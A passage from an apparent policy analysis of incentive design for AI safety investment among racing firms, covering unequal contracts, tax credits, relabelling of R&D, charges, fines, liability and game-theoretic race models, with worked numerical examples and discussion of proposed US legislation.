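Segal also mentions in a footnote that the party making the offers can remove the bad equilibrium by promising a large payment to anyone who accepts while someone else refuses. In the example, the designer offers each firm 13 for being safe if its rival is also safe, and 21 if its rival is not. If its rival is safe, a firm earns 53 by being safe and 52 by cutting corners. If its rival is unsafe, it earns 26 by being safe and 25 by cutting corners. Safety is therefore dominant, so both firms are safe and the designer pays each of them 13, or 26 in all. The designer never has to pay the 21, but promising it makes safety worthwhile for each firm even if its rival is unsafe.

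*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) works out the minimum cost of such a scheme for someone who can't change the rules of a game or fine the players, and can only promise them money. To make a chosen outcome dominant, this person must actually pay the sum of what each player could gain by deviating while all the others comply, which is 12 + 12 = 24 in the example. Paying each firm only 12 would leave it indifferent when its rival is safe, so the other 2 units here make safety strictly better. The proof relies on promising as much as necessary in all other situations, since those situations don't arise.

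The same theorem implies that the minimum cost is zero in coordination games where mutual safety is already an equilibrium, because no firm gains by deviating from it. In the earlier example of the three-month test, with an accident costing the firm $25 billion, a firm that skips the test loses $50 million if its rival runs it and gains $50 million if its rival also skips it. A designer could promise $60 million to any firm that runs the test while its rival skips it. Running the test would then be dominant for both firms, and the designer would pay nothing because neither would skip it.

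According to Monderer and Tennenholtz, this approach depends on the designer being able to observe what each firm did and on the firms believing that the designer will pay. A foundation that has put the money in escrow can convince firms that it will pay more easily than a ministry whose budget the legislature may cut next year. The design also gives a safe firm a reason to encourage an auditor to conclude that its rival cut corners, even when that is false, because the safe firm then receives 8 more.

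### Offering more to one firm than to another

Chan (2025) notes in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that in many real situations each contract can depend only on what its own recipient does. Even then, a designer can spend less than 42 by offering 21 to A and 13 to B for being safe.

A's offer makes safety the dominant strategy for A. B's offer doesn't do the same for B, because if A were unsafe, B would earn 18 by being safe and 25 by cutting corners. But B can see A's offer and work out that A will be safe. B then earns 53 by being safe and 52 by cutting corners, so B is safe too. Game theorists call this reasoning iterated dominance, which means removing the choices that no firm would make and then checking what is dominant in the remaining game. The total cost is 34.

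The designer saves money because only the first firm needs a payment large enough to make safety worthwhile when all its rivals are unsafe. Suppose each of five firms gains 20 from cutting corners when its four rivals are unsafe, and 2 less for each rival that is safe. The designer puts the firms in any order and offers each one slightly more than it would gain from cutting corners if only the firms before it were safe. The offers are 21, 19, 17, 15 and 13.

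| Design | Cost with two firms | Cost with five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to every firm | 42 | 105 |
| Unequal offers | 34 | 85 |
| Offers that depend on what rivals do | 26 | 65 |

The theory behind unequal offers goes back to Segal (2003), *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, which asks what happens when someone making offers can't steer the recipients to a preferred equilibrium, or can't give them different terms. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, presents the main result with two identical agents, each of whom loses 1 by acting if the other also acts and 2 by acting alone. Paying each agent 1 makes acting together an equilibrium, but leaves another in which neither acts. Paying one agent 2 and the other 1 removes that second equilibrium. More generally, any set of offers that guarantees everyone's participation costs at least as much as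 one that ranks the agents and pays each enough to act when only those ranked earlier do, so the cheapest guarantee treats identical agents differently.

Unequal offers save money only when investing in safety becomes more attractive as more firms do it. If a firm gained more from cutting corners against a safe rival than against an unsafe one, every firm would need the same high payment.

A funder may also be unable to see what individual firms do. It might, for instance, pay every lab a bonus if the industry goes a year without a serious accident. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) studies a team whose employer observes only whether the whole project succeeded. Suppose a project has three workers and succeeds only if all three tasks are completed. Effort costs each worker about 1, and a worker who shirks still completes the task half the time. One worker must be willing to work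 even if the other two shirk. That worker's effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, so the bonus has to be 8. The next worker can count on one colleague to work and needs a bonus of 4, and the last can count on two and needs 2.

Winter's example also shows why a strict joint bonus fails. His first worker can still earn the bonus when the others shirk, because their tasks may succeed anyway. As the chance of that success falls toward zero, the bonus the first worker needs grows without limit. Under a strict joint bonus, the corresponding chance is zero, because a firm never gets the bonus if its rival is unsafe.

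### The fairness objection

Winter's three workers have costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and their optimal bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2. A negligible difference in cost doubles a worker's bonus, and the worker with the lowest cost gets the largest one. In the two-firm example, A ends up with 61 and B with 53, even though they behave identically. B could reasonably complain that the designer is financing its competitor. This objection could also make the scheme fail, because B prefers safety by a margin of only 1 and the theory assumes that B cares only about money.

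A designer could assign the larger offer by public lottery, giving each firm an equal chance at it. Or it could pay both firms 17, which also costs 34 in total and makes safety risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a firm with no idea what its rival will do. But mutual corner-cutting would still be an equilibrium under equal payments, whereas the unequal offers rule it out. Chan shows that in a wide class of games, offers made in sequence, like the unequal ones here, are the cheapest for any designer who is at least as pessimistic as the risk-dominance rule about how recipients will behave.

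Secrecy is another possible answer. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) returns to Winter's team but lets the employer make private offers. With two workers, an effort cost of 1 and a shirker who succeeds half the time, the cheapest public bonuses that guarantee both will work are 4 and 2. If neither worker knows who ranks first, the cheapest option is to pay each about 2.67, for a total of 5.33 instead of 6, because each worker's uncertain position gives the other some assurance. The advantage disappears if workers can prove to each other what they were offered, and AI firms would have good reason to do that. A government would also struggle to keep its payments secret.

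Private offers can fail for another reason. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when each recipient sees only its own terms and assumes, even after an unexpected offer, that the others received the offers it expected them to get. A designer who privately promised A 21 would be tempted to offer A 13 instead once B had agreed, and B would know this.

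Unequal pay isn't always the cheapest solution, even among firms that differ. In *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) identify conditions under which equal rewards are optimal for a team whose members differ in productivity. Where a designer can observe both firms, the offer of 13 or 21 treats them identically and costs only 26. Unequal offers are worth the resentment mainly when one firm's payment can't depend on what the other does. In that case, if the firms differ, the larger offer should go to the firm whose gain rises least when its rival becomes unsafe, because the designer has to cover that increase.

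### Paying firms that would be safe anyway

The calculations so far assume that every firm would cut corners without the payment, but some would not. A firm that sells to hospitals may run extensive tests because its customers insist on them. A payment to that firm is non-additional, meaning that it rewards the firm for tests it would have run anyway.

Suppose a designer pays 21 to each of five firms, and two of them would have been safe anyway. The total bill is 105, of which 42 goes to those two firms. The other three change their choice, so each changed choice costs 35. In general, the cost per changed choice is the payment divided by the share of recipients who change, which here is 21 / 0.6 = 35. If only one of the five changed, the cost per changed choice would be 105.

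Small payments can be the most wasteful. If the designer offered 10, the three firms that needed 21 would keep cutting corners, and the two firms that were already safe would collect 20 in total. The designer could truthfully report that every firm it paid had met the safety standard, even though the payments had changed no firm's behavior. Evaluators of real subsidies try to estimate what recipients would have done without the money by comparing them with similar firms that got nothing.

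Knowing which firms would be safe anyway can save the designer money, because those firms don't need to be paid and their rivals need less assurance. In the five-firm example, with two firms known to be safe, the other three need offers of only 17, 15 and 13, for a total of 45, or 15 per changed choice instead of 35. But if firms know that the designer pays only those that would otherwise cut corners, a careful firm has a reason to look reckless, perhaps by threatening to drop tests that it intends to run.

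### A larger prize for the winner

Some proposals would speed up beneficial AI by rewarding the first firm to develop it, for example with a cash prize or an exclusive government contract. Unless firms must meet safety requirements to win, the reward gives them even more reason to underinvest in safety.

If a prize of 20 is added to the example, an unsafe firm wins it against a safe rival, and firms that make the same choice split it. Two safe firms now earn 50 each, and two unsafe firms earn 35 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 72 and the safe firm still earns 5. The gain from cutting corners rises from 12 to 22 against a safe rival and from 20 to 30 against an unsafe one. In general, a prize adds half its value to both gains. If the designer had already been paying 21 for safety, the new prize would make cutting corners dominant again.

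Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that don't know anyone's capability, doubling how much a team prefers winning to a rival winning halves the safety level. The exception is where teams would have chosen complete safety even if they preferred winning slightly more.

The same kind of prize can have the opposite effect if only safe firms may share it. Suppose the designer divides 26 equally among the safe firms. If both are safe, each gets 13 and earns 53, compared with 52 from cutting corners. If only one is safe, it gets all 26 and earns 31, compared with 25 if it cuts corners too. Safety is therefore dominant at a cost of 26, the same as the offer of 13 or 21, and the designer knows the total in advance. A pot of 65 would also make safety dominant for the five firms in the earlier example.

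When firms share a pot, each firm's share grows if its rivals fail to qualify, so it has less reason to tell them about a better safety test and even more reason to accuse them of cutting corners. The designer has to divide the pot among all the safe firms, because giving it to the first one to qualify would turn safety certification into another race.

### Checklist for a proposed payment

- **Payment difference:** Subtract what the firm would receive if it were unsafe from what it would receive if it were safe. If the answer is zero, the proposal doesn't change the firm's choice.
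- **Gains:** Estimate the gain from cutting corners against a safe rival and against an unsafe one. Include any head start or prize, and look for the small shortcut that pays best.
- **Dominance:** Check that the payment difference exceeds both gains. If it exceeds only the gain against a safe rival, ask why each firm would expect the other to be safe.
- **Additionality:** Work out which firms would be safe without the payment, then divide the total cost by the number of choices that change.
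- **Credibility:** If the budget assumes that nobody will claim some of the promised money, find out who holds that money and whether the firms believe they could collect it.
- **Side effects:** Look for anything that rewards finishing first, or that pays a firm more when its rival fails.

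## Designing subsidies, tax credits and bonuses

A subsidy lowers a firm's cost of safety investment whatever its rivals do, while a bonus rewards a firm for achieving a specified safety result. Governments often pay subsidies through tax credits, which cut a firm's tax bill by a fraction of what it spends on an approved activity. The public can pay six times as much for each extra unit of safety work under one credit as under another with the same rate, depending on which spending qualifies.

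### All spending or only the increase

Suppose a firm would spend 100 on safety without help and 120 with a 20 percent credit. If the credit covers all of its safety spending, the government pays 24 for 20 units of extra work, or 1.20 per extra unit. Of that 24, 20 goes to work the firm would have done anyway. If the credit covers only spending above a baseline of 100, the government pays 4 for the same 20 units, or 0.20 each. The firm makes the same decision in both cases because an additional unit costs it 0.80.

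The cheaper design requires knowing what the firm would have spent without the credit. Tax offices can't observe that, so they have to use a proxy such as last year's spending, which firms can manipulate.

If a 20 percent credit applies only to spending above last year's level, an extra unit of safety work earns the firm 0.20 now but raises next year's baseline by one unit, which reduces next year's credit by 0.20. A firm that values next year's money 10 percent less than this year's therefore nets only 0.02, an effective credit of 2 percent. A firm that spends 120 every year collects nothing after the first year, while one that alternates between 80 and 160 spends the same on average and collects 16 every second year. A firm could not run a research team that way, but it can get some of the same benefit by moving invoices and compute purchases from one year to the next.

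In a fast-growing industry like AI, paying for growth that would have happened anyway may be a bigger source of waste. If a lab's safety budget would have risen from 100 to 150 because the whole company was growing, the lab collects 10 without changing any decision. A struggling lab that is cutting its budget from 100 to 60 gets nothing for stopping at 80.

A designer can protect next year's credit by fixing the baseline at a year that ended before anyone proposed the scheme. That works until firms outgrow the old figure, and new firms have no history. The baseline could instead be a share of the firm's resources, such as 5 percent of its compute, so that it grows with the firm. But a firm that already devotes 8 percent to safety would receive credit for three percentage points of existing work, and a firm at 1 percent would gain nothing by raising its share to 3 percent.

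Crediting all safety spending avoids these problems. The case for it is strongest when firms spend little on safety, because paying for their existing work is then cheap.

### Before or after the work

An advance grant helps a firm that wants to do safety work but lacks the cash, such as a small developer or an independent testing company. A well-funded lab can spend the grant on tests it had already planned and use its own money elsewhere. When few firms are racing, though, a grant may still increase such a lab's safety spending. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which UChicago Harris (2026) summarises, extra resources can then lead firms to invest more in both safety and speed.

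Payments made after the safety work is done go only to firms that did it, including any that would have done it anyway. A firm also has to finance the work until it is paid. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a bonus due in three years must be about 28 to be worth 21 today.

A government can also pay in advance and reclaim the money from firms that cut corners. In the two-firm example, a grant of 21 that the government always reclaims from an unsafe firm works like a payment of 21 for being safe. But if the government catches only half of the firms that cut corners, a firm that does so expects to lose only 10.5. That is less than the 12 it gains by cutting corners even against a safe rival.

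### A share of the cost or a fixed sum

A payment that covers a share of the cost affects every decision about how much to spend. A fixed sum for meeting a standard affects only firms that fall short of it and could reach it for roughly that sum. Firms that already meet the standard collect the full amount, and the payment gives no firm a reason to exceed it. But a fixed sum gives firms more reason to cut costs. A firm that finds a way to run the same test for $1 million less keeps the whole saving, compared with only $100,000 under a 90 percent credit.

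Cost-sharing has a more serious limit in a race, because it can't pay a firm more than the firm spends on safety. A safe firm also loses customers to faster rivals, and cost-sharing doesn't cover that loss. Suppose that safety directly costs each firm 15 in the two-firm example. A 25 percent credit pays only 3.75, so cutting corners is still the dominant strategy. A 100 percent credit pays 15, which covers the gain of 12 from cutting corners against a safe rival but not the gain of 20 against an unsafe one, so it is still an equilibrium for both firms to cut corners. A fixed payment or bonus can exceed what the firm spends on safety, so it can also compensate for lost business.

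Cost-sharing works better for decisions that a firm can adjust gradually, such as how many safety researchers to hire. A fixed sum is more likely to work for a decision such as whether to hold back a model for three months, where most of the cost is lost business.

### Firms with no tax to pay

An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing this year to a firm that owes no tax, whereas a refundable credit pays the firm in cash. Making a credit refundable therefore changes the behaviour of loss-making labs and start-ups, but it also gives cash to those that were already doing the safety work.

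A tax credit that isn't refundable may reach only one of two competing firms. Suppose A is an established technology company, while B owes no tax because it is deducting heavy investment. A subsidy of 21 makes A safe, but B gets nothing and stays unsafe. B's payoff more than doubles, from 25 when both firms were unsafe to 52. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) also finds that subsidising a firm only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful.

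### Evidence from research tax credits

No government has run an AI safety credit long enough to evaluate, so the best evidence comes from tax relief for research and development (R&D). In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) studied a British scheme that credited all qualifying R&D and gave smaller companies a better rate. In August 2008 the government raised the asset limit for smaller companies from €43 million to €86 million. Firms just below the new limit could now get the better rate, while similar firms just above it could not.

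The researchers compared 5,888 firms whose assets in 2007, before the reform, were between €61 million and €111 million. Before the reform, R&D spending did not differ significantly between firms just below €86 million and those just above it. Afterwards, firms just below the line spent about £60,400 a year more than those just above it, compared with average R&D spending of £74,000 before the reform. Falling below the line raised a firm's chance of getting the better rate by only about 35 percentage points, because sales and staff numbers also counted. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that the better rate more than doubled R&D among the firms that got it.

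The estimated elasticity was about 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the cost of R&D raised spending on it by roughly 4 percent. The estimate is imprecise because only 329 firms in the sample reported any R&D in 2009–11, but the data rule out an elasticity below 1.1. The response came mainly from firms in industries where companies tend to be short of cash. Among firms with easier access to money, the elasticity was 1.3.

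The table applies these figures to a firm that would spend 100 on safety without a credit.

| Elasticity | Spending with a 20% credit | Public cost per extra unit if the credit covers all spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the earlier example) | 120 | 1.20 |
| 1.3 (UK firms with easier access to money) | 134 | 0.79 |
| 4 (all UK firms near the limit) | 260 | 0.33 |

A frontier lab that can raise billions of dollars probably belongs nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying their large estimate to firms of every size. They calculate that each pound of public money generated £3.90 of extra R&D among profitable smaller firms, £2.90 among smaller firms that took the relief as cash, and £1.50 among large companies. The figure for large companies assumes an elasticity of 1.1 because the study didn't measure their response.

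Most of the increase also came from firms that were already doing research. A safety credit might enlarge existing safety teams without persuading firms that have none to start one. Firms may also respond less to a discount on safety than to the same discount on R&D, because R&D usually helps a firm compete, while some safety work slows its products down.

The finding that transfers best to AI safety is that the relief also increased innovation at other companies working on similar technology, as Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) report in the journal version of the study. In the earlier version, they found this effect in small technical fields, where one firm's extra R&D raised a related firm's patenting by about 40 percent as much as it raised the firm's own. Published safety research could help rival labs in the same way, which would justify a subsidy even for a firm that faced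 no race.

### Proposed credits for AI safety

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a publicly available policy for managing risks as its models grow more capable. The group suggests that the credit expire after ten years.

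The credit could pay mostly for work a developer was already funding, although Haykel writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, that the spending requirement ensures it pays for new work. In his worked example, a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending receives 25 percent of the whole amount, or $10 million. Last year's spending determines only whether the developer qualifies. A developer that spent $40 million last year would get nothing if it spent the same amount this year, but about $10 million if it spent $40.1 million. The public would then pay roughly $100 for each extra dollar of research.

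The size of the benefit in the example is also unclear, because Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the developer pays no tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its spending. He suggests that loss-making developers could receive a refundable credit or one they could transfer to another company.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, *SMU Law Review*, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that combines a credit for AI safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The scheme would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft, the research credit would cover work on aligning models with their developers' intentions, testing them against attacks, and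 making their reasoning understandable.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) uses the title phrase for such rewards. He models the research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into rare diseases. He sets no rate for this credit. For customers, he gives the example of a 10 percent credit on each token (the unit of text by which AI companies often charge) bought from a certified system. Firms that demonstrated leadership in safety would also get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data.

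Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favour incentives partly because a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They offer this as a reply to opponents of AI regulation in the United States, who argue that rules would slow American firms and help China gain on them. Arbel adds that legislators can present a credit as an investment in American leadership, and that foreign developers would have to meet American safety standards if they wanted their US customers to receive the credit.

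This answers the political objection better than the strategic one. If a credit persuades a lab to test a model for another month, the government can compensate the lab for lost profit, but the country still gets the model a month later. The strategic objection therefore loses its force only for safety work that doesn't slow development, or that makes customers more willing to adopt the product.

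Arbel's proposals also have to meet the dominance condition. Like all cost-sharing, the research credit can't by itself outweigh a large loss of business. He claims only that it would influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He cites the hundreds of rare-disease drugs approved after the 1983 law as evidence that even rich companies respond to such a credit. But the law also gave developers seven years of market exclusivity, so the approvals don't show what the credit achieved alone.

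The customer credit could do more, since it helps a safe firm win back business, but at 10 percent it is still small. In the two-firm example, even if a certified firm raised its price enough to keep the whole credit, it would need sales of more than 200 for the credit to exceed 20. The credit would also be expensive. If a lab with $10 billion of eligible annual sales already met the standard, its customers would receive $1 billion a year without any change in the lab's behaviour.

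A procurement preference passes the test if it is strict enough. Suppose new government contracts bring 26 in profit, which firms making the same choice split equally. If only safe firms can win the contracts, safety is dominant, as it was for the shared prize in the previous section. If a safe firm instead wins three-quarters of the work when competing with an unsafe one, cutting corners is still dominant. Against a safe rival, a firm earns 58.5 by cutting corners and 53 by being safe, and against an unsafe rival it earns 38 and 24.5 respectively. Contracts of this size would therefore have to exclude unsafe firms altogether.

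Arbel also proposes medals and public rankings. As a precedent, he cites a US workplace safety programme whose participants have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces are more likely to join such a programme and to be accepted, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the recognition caused.

### Relabelling

A firm can collect a safety credit by relabeling ordinary product work as safety work. This is easy in AI because the same work often serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions and stop inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. The eight research areas in the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, which many software companies work on anyway.

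Relabelling other work as safety work can use up much of the subsidy. If a firm reports that its safety spending has risen from 100 to 120, but half of the rise is relabelled product work, the subsidy costs twice as much per extra unit of real safety work. If the baseline is fixed, the firm can also relabel the work once and collect the subsidy on it every year.

China's experience shows that the problem can be large. The Chinese government cut taxes for firms whose R&D exceeded a set share of their sales. Some firms reached the threshold partly by reporting administrative expenses as R&D (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017, an early summary). The full study, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), estimates that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D.

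Their simulations suggest that a threshold works better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common. This is probably because a firm gains nothing from relabelling a little if it still misses the threshold, and nothing from relabelling more once it has passed. Under the 25 percent AI credit, however, a firm that had passed last year's total would still earn 25 cents for every further dollar it relabelled.

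The British evidence is more encouraging. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no matching change in administrative and other expenses at the €86 million line. Patenting also rose by about 60 percent, even though firms didn't need patents to claim the relief. An evaluator of a safety credit would have no equally convenient check. As Arbel acknowledges, many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable, so a lab can appear to have improved safety by building a stronger model.

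Supporters of safety credits reply that definitions and audits can limit the problem. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft recommends starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refining them as the field matures. Arbel also argues that labs already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies.

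That argument addresses firms diverting money into capability research, but relabelling is easier, because a firm only has to claim credit for work it was going to do anyway. A subsidy too small to be worth cheating for may also be too small to change the firm's dominant strategy.

Definitions would help, but even established ones become unclear as the technology changes. The US research credit has four core criteria, yet Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026) reported that developers still lacked clear guidance on how these apply to software written with AI. A safety credit could begin with costs that leave an outside record, such as payments to independent testers. An auditor can check an invoice for a test more easily than a claim that an engineer spent half the year on safety. But the credit would then miss much of the research that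 labs do themselves.

### Legislation by October 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress to include its credit in the 2025 budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package that July without the credit. By early October 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a tax credit for AI safety. The closest proposal, described in FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, is a bill that would refund 30 percent of the cost of teaching employees to use and build AI, up to $2,500 per employee per year. A Senate bill would pay for results through prize competitions, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported, but the prizes are for research in general.

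The US subsidises AI research even when it has nothing to do with safety. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts the general research credit at up to 20 percent of spending above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simplified method. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to update the credit's rule on computer costs, a request that Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supported. The general credit would reduce the advantage of a separate safety credit. If a lab could claim 14 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety research, safety research would become only about 13 percent cheaper relative to capability research. To preserve the safety credit's full advantage, Congress would have to let firms claim it on top of the general credit.

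Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a different approach in September 2026. AI developers would have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and government auditors would test their products. The Senate majority leader was helping to negotiate this mandate, although Arbel had argued in April that there was little political appetite for such mandates. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign it.

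## Designing taxes, fines and liability

A government can achieve the same effect as a subsidy, without spending the money, by charging firms that cut corners on safety. But a charge can also drive firms away, and a firm that has caused a disaster may be unable to pay.

### A charge the government never collects

Suppose the government charges 21 to any firm in the two-firm example that cuts corners. If B is safe, A earns 40 by being safe and 31 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 5 by being safe and 4 by cutting corners. Safety is dominant for both firms, so neither cuts corners and the government collects nothing, whereas the equivalent subsidy would cost it 42.

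Each firm then earns 40, compared with 25 in the unregulated race, so the threat of the charge makes both richer. Both gain only if the charge applies to both. If the government could charge only A, A would still choose safety, but B would cut corners and A's earnings would fall from 25 to 5. A subsidy of 21 to A alone would instead leave A with 26. A firm whose main rival is abroad therefore has good reason to oppose a charge.

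### Fines paid to a safe rival

A fine can go to a rival firm instead of the government. Suppose an unsafe firm must pay 21 to a safe rival, and neither pays when both make the same choice.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 40, 40 | 26, 31 |
| **A is unsafe** | 31, 26 | 25, 25 |

Safety is again the dominant strategy, because it earns a firm more whatever its rival does (40 rather than 31, or 26 rather than 25). One firm receives what the other pays, so the budget balances in every cell. A firm that stays safe while its rival cuts corners also gets some compensation, whereas under the ordinary charge it earns only 5.

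With more firms, the fine can be smaller. In the earlier case of five firms, each gains 20 from cutting corners when its four rivals are unsafe, and 2 less for each rival that is safe. If the safe firms share all the fines equally, a fine of 13 is enough. A firm that is the only safe one collects 52, and a firm that is the only one cutting corners pays 13 to gain 12. A fine paid to the treasury would have to exceed 20.

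The drawback is that firms have a stronger motive to make false accusations. If both firms are safe and A persuades an auditor that B is unsafe, A gains 21, compared with 8 under the earlier offer of 13 or 21.

### Charges compared with subsidies

The table shows the two-firm example at different rates. Where it gives two figures, the first applies if both firms are safe and the second if both are unsafe.

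| Rate | Each firm earns under a charge | Government collects | Each firm earns under a subsidy | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 15 | 40 or 10 | 0 or 30 | 55 or 25 | 30 or 0 |
| 21 | 40 | 0 | 61 | 42 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

If the rate is too low, such as 10, both firms cut corners under either instrument. The charge also takes 10 from each firm, so the government earns revenue from a policy that has failed, and a finance ministry may be reluctant to give up that income by raising the rate.

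Setting a subsidy too high is expensive, since a rate of 60 costs 120 for the same result. A charge of 60 costs nothing in the table because the table assumes the government never makes a mistake. If the government wrongly charged a safe firm one time in twenty, the firm would expect to lose 3 at a rate of 60 and about 1 at a rate of 21. A high charge combined with a vague definition of "unsafe" could also lead firms to abandon products that would have done little harm.

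A charge for cutting corners and a subsidy for being safe have opposite effects on the number of firms. Suppose a start-up would earn 15 by cutting corners and lose 3 by being safe. With a charge of 21, it loses money either way and leaves the market. With a subsidy of 21, it earns 18 by being safe and stays. The subsidy would also attract newcomers that couldn't otherwise compete safely, and in several of the models described earlier, more competitors mean less safety. Driving firms out doesn't always improve safety, though, because a firm may move to a country without the charge and carry on as before.

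Charges are also harder to defend politically, especially when they fall on foreign companies. After the European Union announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A subsidy provokes no such reaction, but a government would have to explain to voters why it was paying some of the world's richest companies to invest in safety.

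### Charging for the harm itself

A charge of 21 is just large enough to change the firms' behaviour. This minimum charge can be much larger or smaller than a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that a choice imposes on others.

In the first section's example, skipping a $2 million test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $1 billion and everyone else $12 billion. The expected harm to others is $12 million, so that is the Pigouvian tax on skipping the test. But any charge above $1 million would make the firm run the test, because skipping it saves the firm $2 million and adds $1 million to its own expected loss.

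Either charge works when the government knows what the test costs, but the Pigouvian tax has an advantage when it doesn't. The test is worth $13 million to everyone combined, so a firm should run it only if it costs less than that.

| Cost of the test | Charge of $2 million | Pigouvian tax of $12 million | Fine of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it |
| $9 million | Skips it and pays | Runs it | Runs it |
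| $20 million | Skips it and pays | Skips it and pays | Runs it |

Only the Pigouvian tax produces the right decision in every row. In the last row, the firm pays the tax and skips the test, which is the better outcome because the test costs more than it is worth. A designer who wants the test run anyway would need a higher charge.

Calculating the tax requires an estimate of how much the test reduces the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure for advanced AI. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, the tax should be $1.2 million, and if it is one in a hundred, the tax should be $120 million. Liability does not require an official estimate. A firm that must pay the other victims $12 billion after a disaster faces the same expected cost of $12 million, and it can use its own knowledge of the risk. However, it faces that full cost only if it has $12 billion to pay.

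### When rivals do the punishing

Fines reduce a firm's profits, but in a race competitors can also affect its speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds this effect to the repeated race from the second section. As before, *s* is an unsafe firm's speed relative to a safe one, and *p* is the chance of disaster for a firm that is always unsafe.

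Some safe firms now punish a rival after an unsafe round by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Others reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows the firm that does it. In the simulations, firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

Without these sanctions, firms tend to cut corners unless *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 when unsafe firms are 50 percent faster. Punishment lowers that boundary even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. If each loses *k* steps per round in a long race, the boundary falls to about

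1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*k*).

When *s* is 1.5, a punishment of 0.75 halves the unsafe firm's speed and lowers the boundary to 0.67. The unsafe firm still beats the punisher but takes longer, so its average payoff per round falls. A punishment of 1.5 stops both firms and lowers the boundary to 0.33, which covers the whole region where firms would earn more if both were safe.

Punishment suppresses useful innovation in a low-risk race when it slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot. Even when *p* is below 0.33, the punisher can then overtake an unsafe rival and win the prize. Other firms copy the punisher, and slow development spreads in a race where fast development would have brought higher payoffs. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but their model leaves out harm to the public, which could justify the slower pace.

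Rewards don't have this side effect. A reward lowers the boundary only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps and speeds up the recipient by 3, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a firm that gives rewards always does worse than a safe firm that accepts help and gives none, so rewarders remain rare. Rewarders help safe firms displace unsafe ones in riskier races. In a low-risk race, unsafe firms then displace the safe ones again, so fast development survives.

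In the middle region, where firms cut corners although they would earn more if both were safe, punishment usually works at least as well as reward, unless the reward is expensive for the giver and worth much more to the recipient. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

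These results don't transfer directly to government fines, because a regulator doesn't fall behind in the race when it punishes a firm. In a more relevant check, the researchers gave unsafe firms some chance of being caught in each round and losing that round's earnings, and their results held. When the final prize is large enough, confiscating current income does little to deter firms. A fine based on a lab's current sales could fail for the same reason.

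### An early case for taxing AI

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) proposed taxing the winner of the race. They thought perhaps half a dozen teams in the world could compete seriously for AGI.

In the model, the race is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting a loss. A team without active rivals that buys *x* units of research succeeds with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x*), where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* measures the difficulty. If the prize is worth 1 and research costs *c* per unit, this team buys *a*/*c* − *b* units.

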